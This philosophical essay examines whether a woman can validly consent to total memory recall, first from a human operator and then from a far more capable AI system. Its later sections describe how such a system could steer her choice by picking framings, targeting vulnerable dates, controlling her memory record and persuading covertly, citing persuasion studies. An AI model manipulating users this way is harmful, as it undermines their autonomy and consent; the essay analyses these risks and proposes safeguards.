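Her choice is voluntary if nobody forces or manipulates her. Missing Keith doesn't make it involuntary, but a salesman who promised she would "have him back" would be exploiting her grief. If the person offering the enhancement knew far more than she did, they might influence her in ways she couldn't detect.

### Paul's argument

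The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, asks the reader to imagine an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it, but that nobody can understand it beforehand. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned without it, and also changes what she cares about or how she defines herself. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

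People often make big decisions by imagining each possible future and choosing the one they prefer. Paul argues that this method fails for transformative experiences. Gillian can't imagine the afternoon well enough to judge how good or bad it would be for her, and she doesn't know what she will value when it is over.

The part about imagination is only partly convincing here. Gillian has remembered things all her life, and full recall would resemble ordinary remembering in some respects. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that such resemblances can give someone enough partial knowledge to estimate how desirable a new experience would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a person who has never tasted a yellow grape but has eaten green and red ones. Reliving sixty years in an afternoon may resemble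 ordinary remembering much less than one grape resembles another. Still, Gillian would learn a good deal about how reliving feels from ten minutes in the chair.

She could not learn from ten minutes what she will find out or how she will respond. At present she values having been a dutiful daughter, and she would consider it a harm to stop believing that she was one. Afterwards she might value knowing the truth more, and think she had wasted forty years being proud of something that didn't happen.

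Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally if they ask instead whether they want to discover who they will become. Gillian might want this, but that would be a poor reason to ignore her daughter, who has not asked for her mother to change.

### Asking people who have done it

Gillian could also rely on other people's experience. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what they saw. It seems reasonable to look, even without knowing what it will be like.

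Paul objects that someone who chooses this way is not choosing based on what the experience is like, and that she should assign the values herself in a decision this personal. That seems too strict as a general rule, since people often take a friend's advice about where to live without giving up their independence. The objection is stronger when the advice comes from vampires, because the bite may have changed their standards as well as their lives.

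Nobody has looked inside Gillian's box. The people whose experience comes closest are those with HSAM and those who report a life review, but neither group acquired their memories the way she would.

Even hearing from many people who have had the procedure might not be enough. Suppose 100 people have had it and 90 are glad. Ten of the 100 had, like Gillian, built their life story around one decision, and only two of those ten are glad. Her chance of being glad then looks more like 20% than 90%, but she would know this only if somebody had counted that group separately. The philosopher Sarah Moss makes a similar point about childbirth, that a woman can't apply the overall figure to herself unless she can rule out belonging to a group for whom the figure is different.

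### How much say the later woman should have

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks which values a person should use to make a decision that may change her values. He proposes that she treat herself as a group of past, present and future selves, and choose the option that ranks highest on their combined values. She can estimate her future values from what has happened to other people, and weight each possibility by its likelihood.

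Suppose that Gillian now rates accepting the offer at 3 out of 10 and refusing it at 6. If she accepts, her later self will rate having accepted at 8. Let *w* be the weight she gives to her later self, between 0 and 1, so that her present self has a weight of 1 − *w*. Then:

- Accepting scores 3(1 − *w*) + 8*w* = 3 + 5*w*.
- Refusing scores 6, because her values would stay the same and her later self would also rate it at 6.

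Accepting is the better choice only if 3 + 5*w* is greater than 6, so *w* must be more than 0.6. She can't work out from the numbers 3, 6 and 8 whether *w* should be that high. Several reasonable ways to choose *w* give different answers. The table assumes that she lives to 85.

| How Gillian sets the weights | *w* | Accepting | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| By adult years with each set of values (40 behind her, 25 ahead) | 0.38 | 4.9 | 6 |
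| Equally | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| By who has to live with the result | close to 1 | close to 8 | 6 |

Two people can agree on every rating and still give her different advice. Someone who thinks the future matters most will tell her to accept, while someone who thinks she should be loyal to the life she has led will tell her to refuse.

The ratings are also uncertain. If there is a 30% chance that Gillian's later self will rate accepting at only 2, the average later rating falls to 6.2, and *w* would have to be above 0.93. Her later self might also use the scale more generously. If that self's 8 meant no more than her present 5, accepting would score 3 + 2*w*, which can never reach 6. Pettigrew has proposed a way to match the scales, but philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons work. Paul also objects that his method makes Gillian treat her future self as another person whose interests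 she has to balance against her own.

The calculation is still useful because it shows Gillian what she would have to believe in order to accept. If she can't say why the later woman's opinion should count for more than 60%, the ratings give her no good reason to go ahead.

### Whether being glad afterwards settles it

Gillian's gladness afterwards may not show that she was right to agree, since the change may have altered the values by which she judges it. A similar problem arises for "nudges", policies that steer people towards a choice without forcing them, such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should leave people better off as they themselves judge it. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that people may approve of a nudge only because it led to an experience that changed their values, a problem Pettigrew takes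 up.

Suppose that in one version of the procedure, Gillian learns that she was afraid, thinks about it for some months, and is glad to know. In another, a side effect makes her pleased with whatever has happened to her. She rates her decision at 8 in both cases, but in the second she would be just as pleased if the machine had shown her nothing, or if someone had stolen her car that afternoon. So her rating alone can't establish that the procedure was good for her. It would help to know her reasons for the rating, and whether she would have accepted them beforehand. For example, she might say that she has stopped blaming herself for being short with Keith, and she would have seen the value of that before the procedure.

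Later approval may not settle the choice either, because Gillian will probably be content whichever option she takes. If she refuses, she may say at 70 that she was sensible to leave the past alone. Pettigrew instead proposes judging a nudge by the combined values of a person's different selves, but the result again depends on the weight given to each self.

Being glad afterwards also can't make up for missing consent. If Gillian's daughter had tricked her into the chair, Gillian might later be grateful for what she learned, but her daughter would still have wronged her. If Gillian agreed properly and later regretted it, her regret would not show that her consent was invalid.

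### The dispute over psychedelic therapy

Doctors and ethicists already face a version of this problem with psilocybin, the active chemical in certain mushrooms. In trials, therapists give it to patients with depression or addiction, along with psychotherapy. A single session can produce experiences that patients cannot describe, and some later report new priorities or beliefs. *Can a psychedelic journey change what you value most?* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which one dose led to lasting changes in healthy volunteers' values, such as a greater appreciation of life.

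Such changes are not certain. An early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies, which Jacobs cites, found that 18% of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5% for the worse, while 25% said their relationships had changed for the better and 7% for the worse. In *A Transformative Trip?*, Beit, Blevins and Evans interviewed 26 people who had taken psychedelics at retreats, and 25 reported changes in their identity, values, desires or behaviour. But these people had chosen to attend a retreat, so they may not be typical.

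Smith and Sisti (2020), in *Ethics and ego dissolution*, propose "enhanced consent". Therapists would tell patients that they might become more spiritual, even if they aren't spiritual now, and that their families might see them as different, then ask whether the patients would find any of these changes difficult. Smith and Sisti also want therapists to warn patients that they may relive a trauma, or seem to remember one they had never known about. Therapists sometimes can't tell whether such new memories are accurate.

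An operator could adapt this for Gillian. He could tell her that she may learn that something she has told her family for years is false, and that some of what she relives may be false too. He could ask what she would do if the afternoon showed that she had been afraid, and whether she would want her daughter to know. These questions would not give her the experience in advance, but she might realize from her answers that she didn't want to go ahead.

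Jacobs thinks that enhanced consent is generally enough for a patient to give permission, but not enough for her to know that the treatment suits her values. He cites a trial of psilocybin for smokers who had typically tried to quit several times before. Many of those who succeeded said afterwards that quitting, the reason they had sought treatment, was one of its least important effects.

Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, replies that patients can sometimes know enough to consent without being able to imagine the experience. A severely depressed person knows that she wants to escape her present state. If the evidence shows that a treatment often helps and seldom does serious harm, she can reasonably choose it, even though it will change her. Villiger cites a pooled analysis in which 57% of patients responded to psychedelic therapy. He acknowledges that the evidence is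 preliminary and comes from carefully supervised trials that excluded people at risk of psychosis. He also doubts that his argument covers most smokers.

It doesn't cover Gillian either. Villiger contrasts the depressed patient with Paul's example of a blind saxophonist considering surgery that would let him see. The saxophonist has built his music and way of life around being blind, and he has no pressing need to escape it. Gillian has likewise built much of her life around the letter, and she is well. A woman tormented for decades by her last conversation with her brother would have a better reason to take the risk.

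Caporuscio (2026), in *The trip is not the transformation*, is more optimistic about consent because she doubts that one session can remake a person. She compares a session to an epiphany and argues that lasting change comes from the choices people make later with a clear head, so the person who consented is still the one deciding how to live. She mentions a study in which people who had taken ayahuasca, another psychedelic, at retreats reported great inner changes, but their friends and families did not observe matching changes.

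This fits some of what might happen to Gillian. She would decide for herself whether to take up the piano again, and she could catch herself being impatient with her daughter. But if she relived her fear clearly enough, she would believe that she had been afraid without deciding to, and her old pride might be gone before she had made any choice.

Jacobs's division therefore seems to fit Gillian's case. She could give the operator valid permission as long as he was honest about how little anyone knew, but neither of them could claim to know that the afternoon's procedure was right for her.

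### Smaller steps

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that people facing a big decision should try to make the change more gradual and keep a way out, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Smith and Sisti note that patients in ordinary psychotherapy can change their minds as they go along, whereas a single dose of psilocybin may leave no time to reconsider.

Gillian could begin with one ordinary month from her thirties, wait two weeks, and then decide whether to continue. She would learn what reliving is like and whether it exhausts her, and she could compare some of what she relived with her old work diaries. But she can't learn from a dull month of surveying how she would react to the week of the letter, which she might find unbearable even if she had enjoyed every trial session.

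Gradual recall could also change her mind without her noticing. Suppose she initially rates refusing at 6 and the complete procedure at 3, and each session raises her rating of the procedure by half a point. After seven sessions she rates it at 6.5 and agrees to it, although no single session changed her much. The trial has worked as it should if her rating rose because she learned that reliving was less frightening than she expected. But if each session made her crave the next, the trial has produced the consent it was supposed to test. She could guard against this by writing down her reasons before every session and showing them to a friend who is not having the procedure.

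Advance instructions could help while Gillian is in the chair. Smith and Sisti discuss patients who agree beforehand that a therapist may hold their hand, then refuse during the session. They say the therapist must respect the refusal, even if the drug has impaired the patient's judgement. If a patient declined hand-holding beforehand but asks for it when distressed, the therapist may sometimes agree, ideally after consulting a colleague. The operator should likewise stop whenever Gillian asks, even if she wrote that he should carry on. But if she set a one-hour limit and then begs for more, he should normally end the session and let her ask again next week, since she would lose very little by waiting.

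Instructions for her life afterwards are harder to justify. Gillian might write that she must not sell her house or confront her cousins for six months. Advance directives for people with dementia apply when they can no longer make decisions themselves, but Gillian would still be a competent adult and could reject the instructions. If the afternoon had changed her very deeply, holding her to them would be rather like holding her to somebody else's wishes. She could still find them useful as advice, particularly if they explained what she had cared about and why.

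### Whether she could change her mind afterwards

Paul points out that a choice can seem reversible when the experience isn't. Someone who leaves the army, for example, can't go back to never having served. Gillian could switch off total access if she disliked it, and her memory of an afternoon of full recall might fade within weeks. But she would probably still know that she had written the letter before her father fell ill, because she can remember a single fact without reliving anything.

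Erasing Gillian's memory of the afternoon would require memory editing, and the editor would have to erase more than that memory. She might since have told her daughter, apologised to a cousin and started piano lessons. If the editor erased only the memory of the afternoon, she would wonder why she was taking lessons. If he erased everything connected with it, her daughter would know something important about her mother that her mother had forgotten, and would have to keep it from her or tell her again.

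It is also unclear who should authorise the erasure. When she arrives in the morning, Gillian might leave an order to erase anything that destroys her pride in having stayed. By evening she might be glad to know the truth and refuse the erasure. The operator would then have to force it on a competent woman or ignore her earlier order, and he should ignore the order. Gillian therefore shouldn't accept the offer on the assumption that she can undo it. If she chooses gradual recall, a long pause would be most useful just before the week of the letter, while she can still decide not to know.

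## When a far more capable system makes the offer

The operator in these examples understands the procedure only a little better than Gillian does, and he doesn't know why she wrote to the college. Suppose instead that the offer comes from a superior system, an agent such as an advanced AI that understands both the enhancement and Gillian far better than she does. It may have examined her brain closely enough to know what she would find, in which case its advice alone could reveal the answer. If it recommended a long pause just before the week of the letter, she could guess that the week contained something unwelcome.

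### Four problems with such an offer

A system like this might be honest, well-meaning and much safer than a human operator. Its advantages would still cause four problems for Gillian's consent.

She can check only some of what the system tells her. She could ask where she was surveying on twenty dates in 1998 and compare its answers with her work diaries. Wrong answers would show that she shouldn't trust it. But correct answers wouldn't show that it was accurate about things the diaries don't record, such as whether she was afraid, because a dishonest system would take care to be accurate wherever she could check.

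It can predict how she would answer each way of asking, so it may be able to choose her answer by choosing its words.

A person may depend on the system that makes the offer. If it looks after her money, medicines and appointments, she may worry about what else will change if she refuses.

The system may also hold or filter her memories afterwards. If total access works only through the system, it determines what she finds when she searches them.

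These problems can occur separately. Gillian may be unable to check a clinic's machine that she encounters once and depends on for nothing else. A simple phone app that stores her recordings may control what she can look up even if it can't predict anything about her.

### Three truthful ways of asking

Suppose the system could describe the afternoon in three ways, all true and including the same facts, but with different emphasis. It can accurately predict how 100 people like Gillian would respond to each description. The numbers in this example are invented.

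| What the system emphasises | People out of 100 who accept |
|---|---|
| She may learn that something she has told her family for forty years is false | 20 |
| What will happen, hour by hour | 50 |
| She will relive an evening with her brother | 85 |

The system will talk about Keith if it is trying to get people to accept, and about the family story if it is trying to get them to refuse. At least 65 of the 100 would answer differently depending on which wording it chose.

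A system that can predict each person separately has even more control. Suppose that knowing how someone responds to one wording doesn't help predict her response to the other two. The share who would refuse all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.15, or 6%. The share who would accept all three is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.85, or 8.5%. By picking the right wording for each person, the system could get as many as 94 people out of 100 to accept, or as few as eight or nine. About 15 would give the same answer whichever wording it used.

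The usual conditions for consent don't rule out this kind of influence, because the person has still heard and understood the facts and nobody has forced them. Human doctors influence patients in the same way, often without meaning to. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the researchers described the results as the chance of surviving, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they described the same results as the chance of dying. But a doctor seldom knows which wording will sway a particular patient, and the next doctor may put it differently.

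Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, described a similar difficulty in *Free to Optimize* (2009). In his example, an AI acts to ensure that someone ends up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 by himself, so it gives him $250. He earns 99.975% of the money, but his work makes no difference to the total, because the AI would have given him the whole million if it had predicted that he would earn nothing. If the AI instead gave him a flat $1,000,000, every dollar he earned would add to his total. Yudkowsky suggests that this would help him more and yet constrain him less.

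A system that chooses its words to get Gillian to say yes is like the AI that tops up the money. If she had been more cautious, it would have used different words and got the same answer. A system that described the afternoon the same way to everyone would also influence her, but her answer would still depend on what she was like.

### How far AI has changed people's minds

The gap between 20 and 85 is much larger than any effect researchers have found when AI tries to persuade people. The largest set of experiments is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), where nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. The most persuasive standard model moved opinions by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the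 same model.

Models were only slightly more persuasive when they had information such as someone's age, party and reasons for their view, gaining less than half a point on average. Giving people a lot of apparent facts worked best. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and one model, when told to use information, made more than 25 checkable claims in each, which is more than anyone could check in that time. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

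If a company trained its system to get more people to accept the procedure, the system might come to tell them more and more false things, even though nobody had instructed it to lie.

The small effect of personal information is only somewhat reassuring. A superior system that had gone through sixty years of Gillian's memories would know how she had answered thousands of earlier requests, which is very different from knowing her age and how she votes.

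A system might also prepare her gradually, by mentioning Keith now and then in the months before making the offer. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a test of something like this with 3,160 registered voters in three American states. Participants first used a chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fit naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

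| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1, which could be chance |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The hidden persuasion was weak partly because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it mentioned. But even those who did see it changed their views far less than people who had the open conversation. Participants with the secretly persuasive version were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

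Gillian would know that the system was making her an offer, so the open conversation is the better comparison. That result may exaggerate the danger, because changing one's mind about a policy in a survey requires no further action, whereas Gillian would have to go and sit in the chair. The result for hidden persuasion may understate the danger. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions restrained, and a chatbot has few natural opportunities to discuss basic income. An assistant that helped Gillian look up her own past could naturally mention Keith almost every day.

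### "Devil's Offers"

If the wording of an offer can determine whether a person accepts it, a well-meaning system might do better not to mention the procedure at all. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Devil's Offers" considers this idea, starting from John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*. In Wright's far future, superintelligent machines called Sophotechs will give people almost any power they want, and the law allows anything peaceful. Before Phaethon takes the tests that will make him a legal adult, his father, Helion, warns him that he will have godlike powers but still have human passions. In one rash moment, a person can destroy his own memory or judgement, and afterwards nobody is allowed to cure him against his will. Phaethon replies that he can't be free to succeed without also being free to make mistakes.

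Yudkowsky agrees that people should be free to harm themselves through their own strength, but he objects to a stronger mind handing them the means. Someone who had to study neuroscience for years before she could alter her own brain might learn some caution on the way, which she would not learn by buying the alteration ready-made. He suggests that the more dangerous an act is, the less outside help people should get with it. He once thought a benevolent superintelligence should offer people many options and do as they asked. He came to suspect he believed this mainly because it was easy to defend to other people, and concluded that such a system might withhold certain choices.

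An offer can harm someone even if they are free to refuse it. Until the system speaks to Gillian, she has no choice about not knowing why she wrote the letter. Afterwards, if she refuses, she is choosing not to know, and her daughter can ask her why. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued more generally in 1982 that a new option can bring responsibility and pressure even to people who don't take it.

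The obvious objection is that this is paternalism. Gillian is a competent adult who for thirty years made measurements that other people built on. A system that kept the procedure from her would be deciding what she could cope with, and she couldn't check that judgement any more than she could check the offer. She couldn't object either, because she wouldn't know the procedure existed. Silence also doesn't avoid the problem of the three wordings, since it is in effect a fourth wording with an acceptance rate of zero.

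Yudkowsky replies that nobody calls gravity a tyrant for not asking people whether they want to float off into space. The comparison is weak here because gravity acts on everyone alike, whereas the system would have judged Gillian in particular. He comes closer to an answer in *Free to Optimize*, where he suggests that the least harmful kind of help might be a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use for their own purposes.

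Another problem with his proposal that people should build dangerous powers for themselves is that, as one reader objected, being able to create a power from scratch isn't a particularly good sign that someone will use it well. A brilliant neuroscientist may be reckless, and Gillian, at 60, would never manage it, however sensible she was. Another reader pointed out that Wright's characters can sign a "werewolf contract", which appoints someone to restrain them by force if they start to damage themselves. Gillian could make a milder arrangement, for example that any acceptance counts only if she repeats it to a friend a month later.

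A system might also answer questions about the procedure but never raise the subject itself. This would favour people who had already heard of it. But if the developers published a list of the subjects the system would not raise, with their reasons, everyone would face the same rule and could argue about it.

### Values in conditions they did not develop in

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, has raised a worry that applies even to a system that isn't trying to manipulate anyone. Machine-learning systems often do well on material like their training data and badly on anything very different. Researchers have made image software classify a panda as a gibbon by changing the picture so slightly that people can't see the difference. They call such an input an adversarial example. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. An AI that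 tried to find out what people most wanted might in effect be searching for adversarial examples, options that people respond to most strongly because their judgement fails there. It might also produce arguments that were extremely persuasive but wrong.

Gillian's longing to see her brother developed over 36 years when nothing could satisfy it. Suppose the system offers her an hour of her past every evening and learns from the hours she asks to repeat. Within a month it might find one evening with Keith in 1988 that she can't stop asking for. Her daughter has stopped ringing because Gillian no longer answers, although the system has given Gillian what she wanted every time.

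One reply is that people can reason, and can notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Dai accepts that feeling and reasoning check each other, but he points out that both can be wrong in the same direction. He also doubts that the check would hold against something that searched hard for a way round it.

It is also unclear how a person's values could be mistaken if they are the standard. Dai answers that a person's values probably make sense only in a small range of circumstances and are more or less random outside it. He thinks it would be wrong to treat the random part as what the person really wants. He admits that he can't state this formally, and nobody has measured where the range ends. Most people who emigrate or have children adjust to conditions unlike those they grew up in, but they usually have years to do so. Dai worries partly that AI could give people new powers faster than their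 moral development can keep up.

### What a better-informed Gillian would say

If Gillian's actual answer depends too much on how the offer is worded, the system might instead consider what she would say if she knew everything relevant and had thought about it calmly. It might be able to predict this better than she could. An offer would then be acceptable if this idealised version of her would consent to it.

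The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the broader theory behind this, which holds that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealised version of him would value. The theory is attractive because it explains how people can be wrong about what they want. For example, someone may care about his new puppy's happiness without knowing that the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. Carlsmith's doubts are about which idealised version should count.

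Carlsmith imagines a version of himself who knows everything and has a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, can't explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand, and insists that a world of happy puppies would be a dreadful mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or gone wrong. Less extreme versions might disagree with each other, depending on the order they learned things in. He could pick the version he now prefers, but he might be torn or mistaken. He could let an idealised self pick, but that is circular, and a brainwashed self would approve of the brainwashing.

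Consent makes these difficulties more pressing. A fully informed Gillian already knows why she wrote the letter, so she has already had the recall that the actual Gillian is deciding whether to have. A partly informed Gillian might avoid this problem, but there are many possible versions of her. Suppose one learns first that she was afraid, and the years she spent caring for her father then look to her like a penance. She would rather have left the past alone. Another reviews those years first, so the fear seems a small detail, and she is glad to know about it. If neither order is better, a system aiming for a particular answer could choose the version of Gillian who gave it, much as it could choose among three wordings.

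Carlsmith allows that idealised selves might still agree on a lot. If nearly every reasonable version of Gillian would refuse, perhaps because the procedure often leaves people with memories that don't feel like their own, the system has a good reason not to offer it. If nearly every version would accept, that would do much less to justify the procedure. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency because they can't ask him and must assume what he would say. The system can ask Gillian, and if she refuses, it doesn't have permission just because it predicts that a wiser Gillian would agree.

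### What makes it reasonable to trust a surgeon

Patients have always accepted offers from people who know far more than they do. If Gillian needed a heart operation, she could not assess the surgeon's explanation or technique, but few people would call her consent invalid.

Gillian would not be relying only on the surgeon's honesty, though. Other doctors assessed the surgeon's training before licensing her, and they can stop her from practising. Gillian can get a second opinion from someone with similar knowledge who gains nothing from the operation. Liability also gives the surgeon a reason to be careful, because a court can hear evidence from other surgeons and award damages.

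These protections sometimes fail. Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon in England, carried out needless operations for years, and colleagues had raised concerns about him long before a court jailed him in 2017. But other surgeons could eventually review his patients' records and say that the operations had been unnecessary. All three protections depend on other people who understand surgery.

No human understands full recall as well as the superior system does. Regulators could still follow a thousand people for five years and judge the procedure by its results, as they do with medicines that work for unknown reasons. That would replace part of what licensing provides, but regulators would have to do more than ask people whether they were glad, because the procedure might have changed the values behind their answers. A second opinion is harder to replace. Another copy of the same system would probably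 share its errors, so Gillian would need a system with similar abilities and nothing to gain, built by a different company. Courts could hold the company behind the original system liable, but only if someone noticed the harm and proved it.

Medical consent relies on the doctor supplying the facts and the patient judging what they are worth to her. The surgeon knows more than Gillian about hearts but less about her life. Even with all these protections, a superior system might surpass her in both kinds of knowledge.

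### A system that remembers what she forgets

The longer Gillian uses such a system, the more information it will have about her that she has forgotten. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that this is a source of power in itself. They define memory power asymmetry as an imbalance in which one party to a relationship can record, keep, retrieve and combine their shared history far better than the other. It differs from a seller's private knowledge of a faulty car because both parties were present when the events happened. The imbalance exists even if nobody misuses it, and people who know that a system will remember everything may start to censor themselves.

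Dorri and Zwick describe four ways in which such an advantage becomes power. A system can bring up a past episode when doing so will most affect its user. It can become the authority on what happened between them. The user can come to need it to manage her own affairs. And over time it can learn where she is vulnerable.

Suppose Gillian remembers the system promising that her recovered memories would belong to her, but its transcript reads that they would be "available" to her. She has no record of her own, so she will probably assume that she misremembered, and she may be right. If the transcript were wrong, she couldn't show it, and she might soon come to remember the transcript's version, since chatbots have easily produced false memories in experiments. The system may also have noticed that she agrees to things more readily in the week of Keith's birthday, and could make the offer then.

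Dorri and Zwick's argument is theoretical, and they present no data of their own. They predict that people benefit when the system has some memory of them, but end up worse off when that memory spans years and covers every part of their lives. Nobody has shown at what point the memory becomes harmful.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered their earlier conversations, another had a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in, and a third had no information about them. People's sense of closeness to the AI, and their view of its usefulness and competence, changed mainly because they used it repeatedly, and less because it had information about them. The versions with personal information did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Five days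 can't show how dependence develops over years, but the result suggests that Gillian could grow attached to a system that had never seen her memories, so limiting the information it has about her might do little to make refusing easier.

Total access could reduce the imbalance between Gillian and the system or increase it, depending on who controls the enhancement. If she could recall every conversation with the system as exactly as it can, it would no longer be the authority on what they had said to each other. But if she could reach those memories only through the system, it would control her record of them as well as its own.

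### Safeguards

A short warning can partly protect people from AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants before a conversation with an AI about politics that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48% without noticeably reducing their trust in AI generally. Also telling them which side the AI would argue for made no clear difference. The warning is easy to give and worth having, but about half of the persuasive effect remained, and a far more capable system could take the warning into account when choosing its words.

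An independent adviser could help with all four problems, if Gillian could find one. A friend who knows her well can't check claims about her brain, but can ask who profits and point out that she always says yes to things in that week of the year. The adviser should receive the same fee whether she accepts or refuses. Another AI could check more, but Dai argues that it is harder to build an AI that defends against manipulation than one that manipulates. A manipulative AI can easily measure whether its target has come to agree, but a defending one has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. Gillian's adviser would therefore be most useful on narrow questions, such as whether the contract allows the company to delete her memories.

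No presentation is completely neutral, since even an hour-by-hour description affects how many people accept. A more practical aim is to stop the system from tailoring the presentation to Gillian. A regulator could set the wording in advance and require the system to use it for everyone. Or the system could present the offer to her in all three ways, on different days, and count her as accepting only if she agreed each time. With the invented figures, between 8 and 20 people in 100 would then accept, depending on how many of the same people agreed to each version. That rule strongly favours refusal, which would be bad for an urgent operation. But Gillian can accept next year if she refuses now, and she can't unlearn what she finds out if she accepts.

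Delay works partly because persuasion fades. In one of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants kept 36% to 42% of the original change a month after their conversations with GPT-4o. If a conversation made Gillian 20 percentage points more likely to accept, a month's wait might reduce that to about eight. If a warning had also halved the initial effect, about four might remain. Nobody has tested the two together, or on a decision like hers. The wait would also have to be free of further conversations about the offer, which is difficult if the system is her everyday assistant. Hidden persuasion has a weak effect, which suggests that a stray remark about Keith would matter less than another full discussion.

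Control of the record would help most with what happens afterwards. Dorri and Zwick propose that people should be able to see what a system remembers about them, understand why it has brought up a particular episode, and challenge or delete entries. For Gillian this would mean a copy that she could search without the system, and a log of what it had shown her and what it had left out. Dorri and Zwick also want systems to be designed to forget, which would suit the company's copy better than hers, since she still needs the dates. Control also carries a risk, because she could delete the record of the evening in the kitchen that contradicts her, though she could always have destroyed evidence without the system, for example by burning the letter from the college.

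Refusal without penalty means that the system goes on managing Gillian's medicines and appointments as before, at the same price. It should also mean that the system stops making the offer until she brings it up herself. Suppose it asks every month, in the most off-putting of the three wordings, and she has a 20% chance of accepting each time. If her answers were independent, the chance that she would refuse all year would be 0.8^12, or about 7%. Real answers aren't independent, and someone with a good reason to refuse in January will probably still have it in June. But a few bad evenings a year might be enough to make her accept, and the system would be able to identify them.
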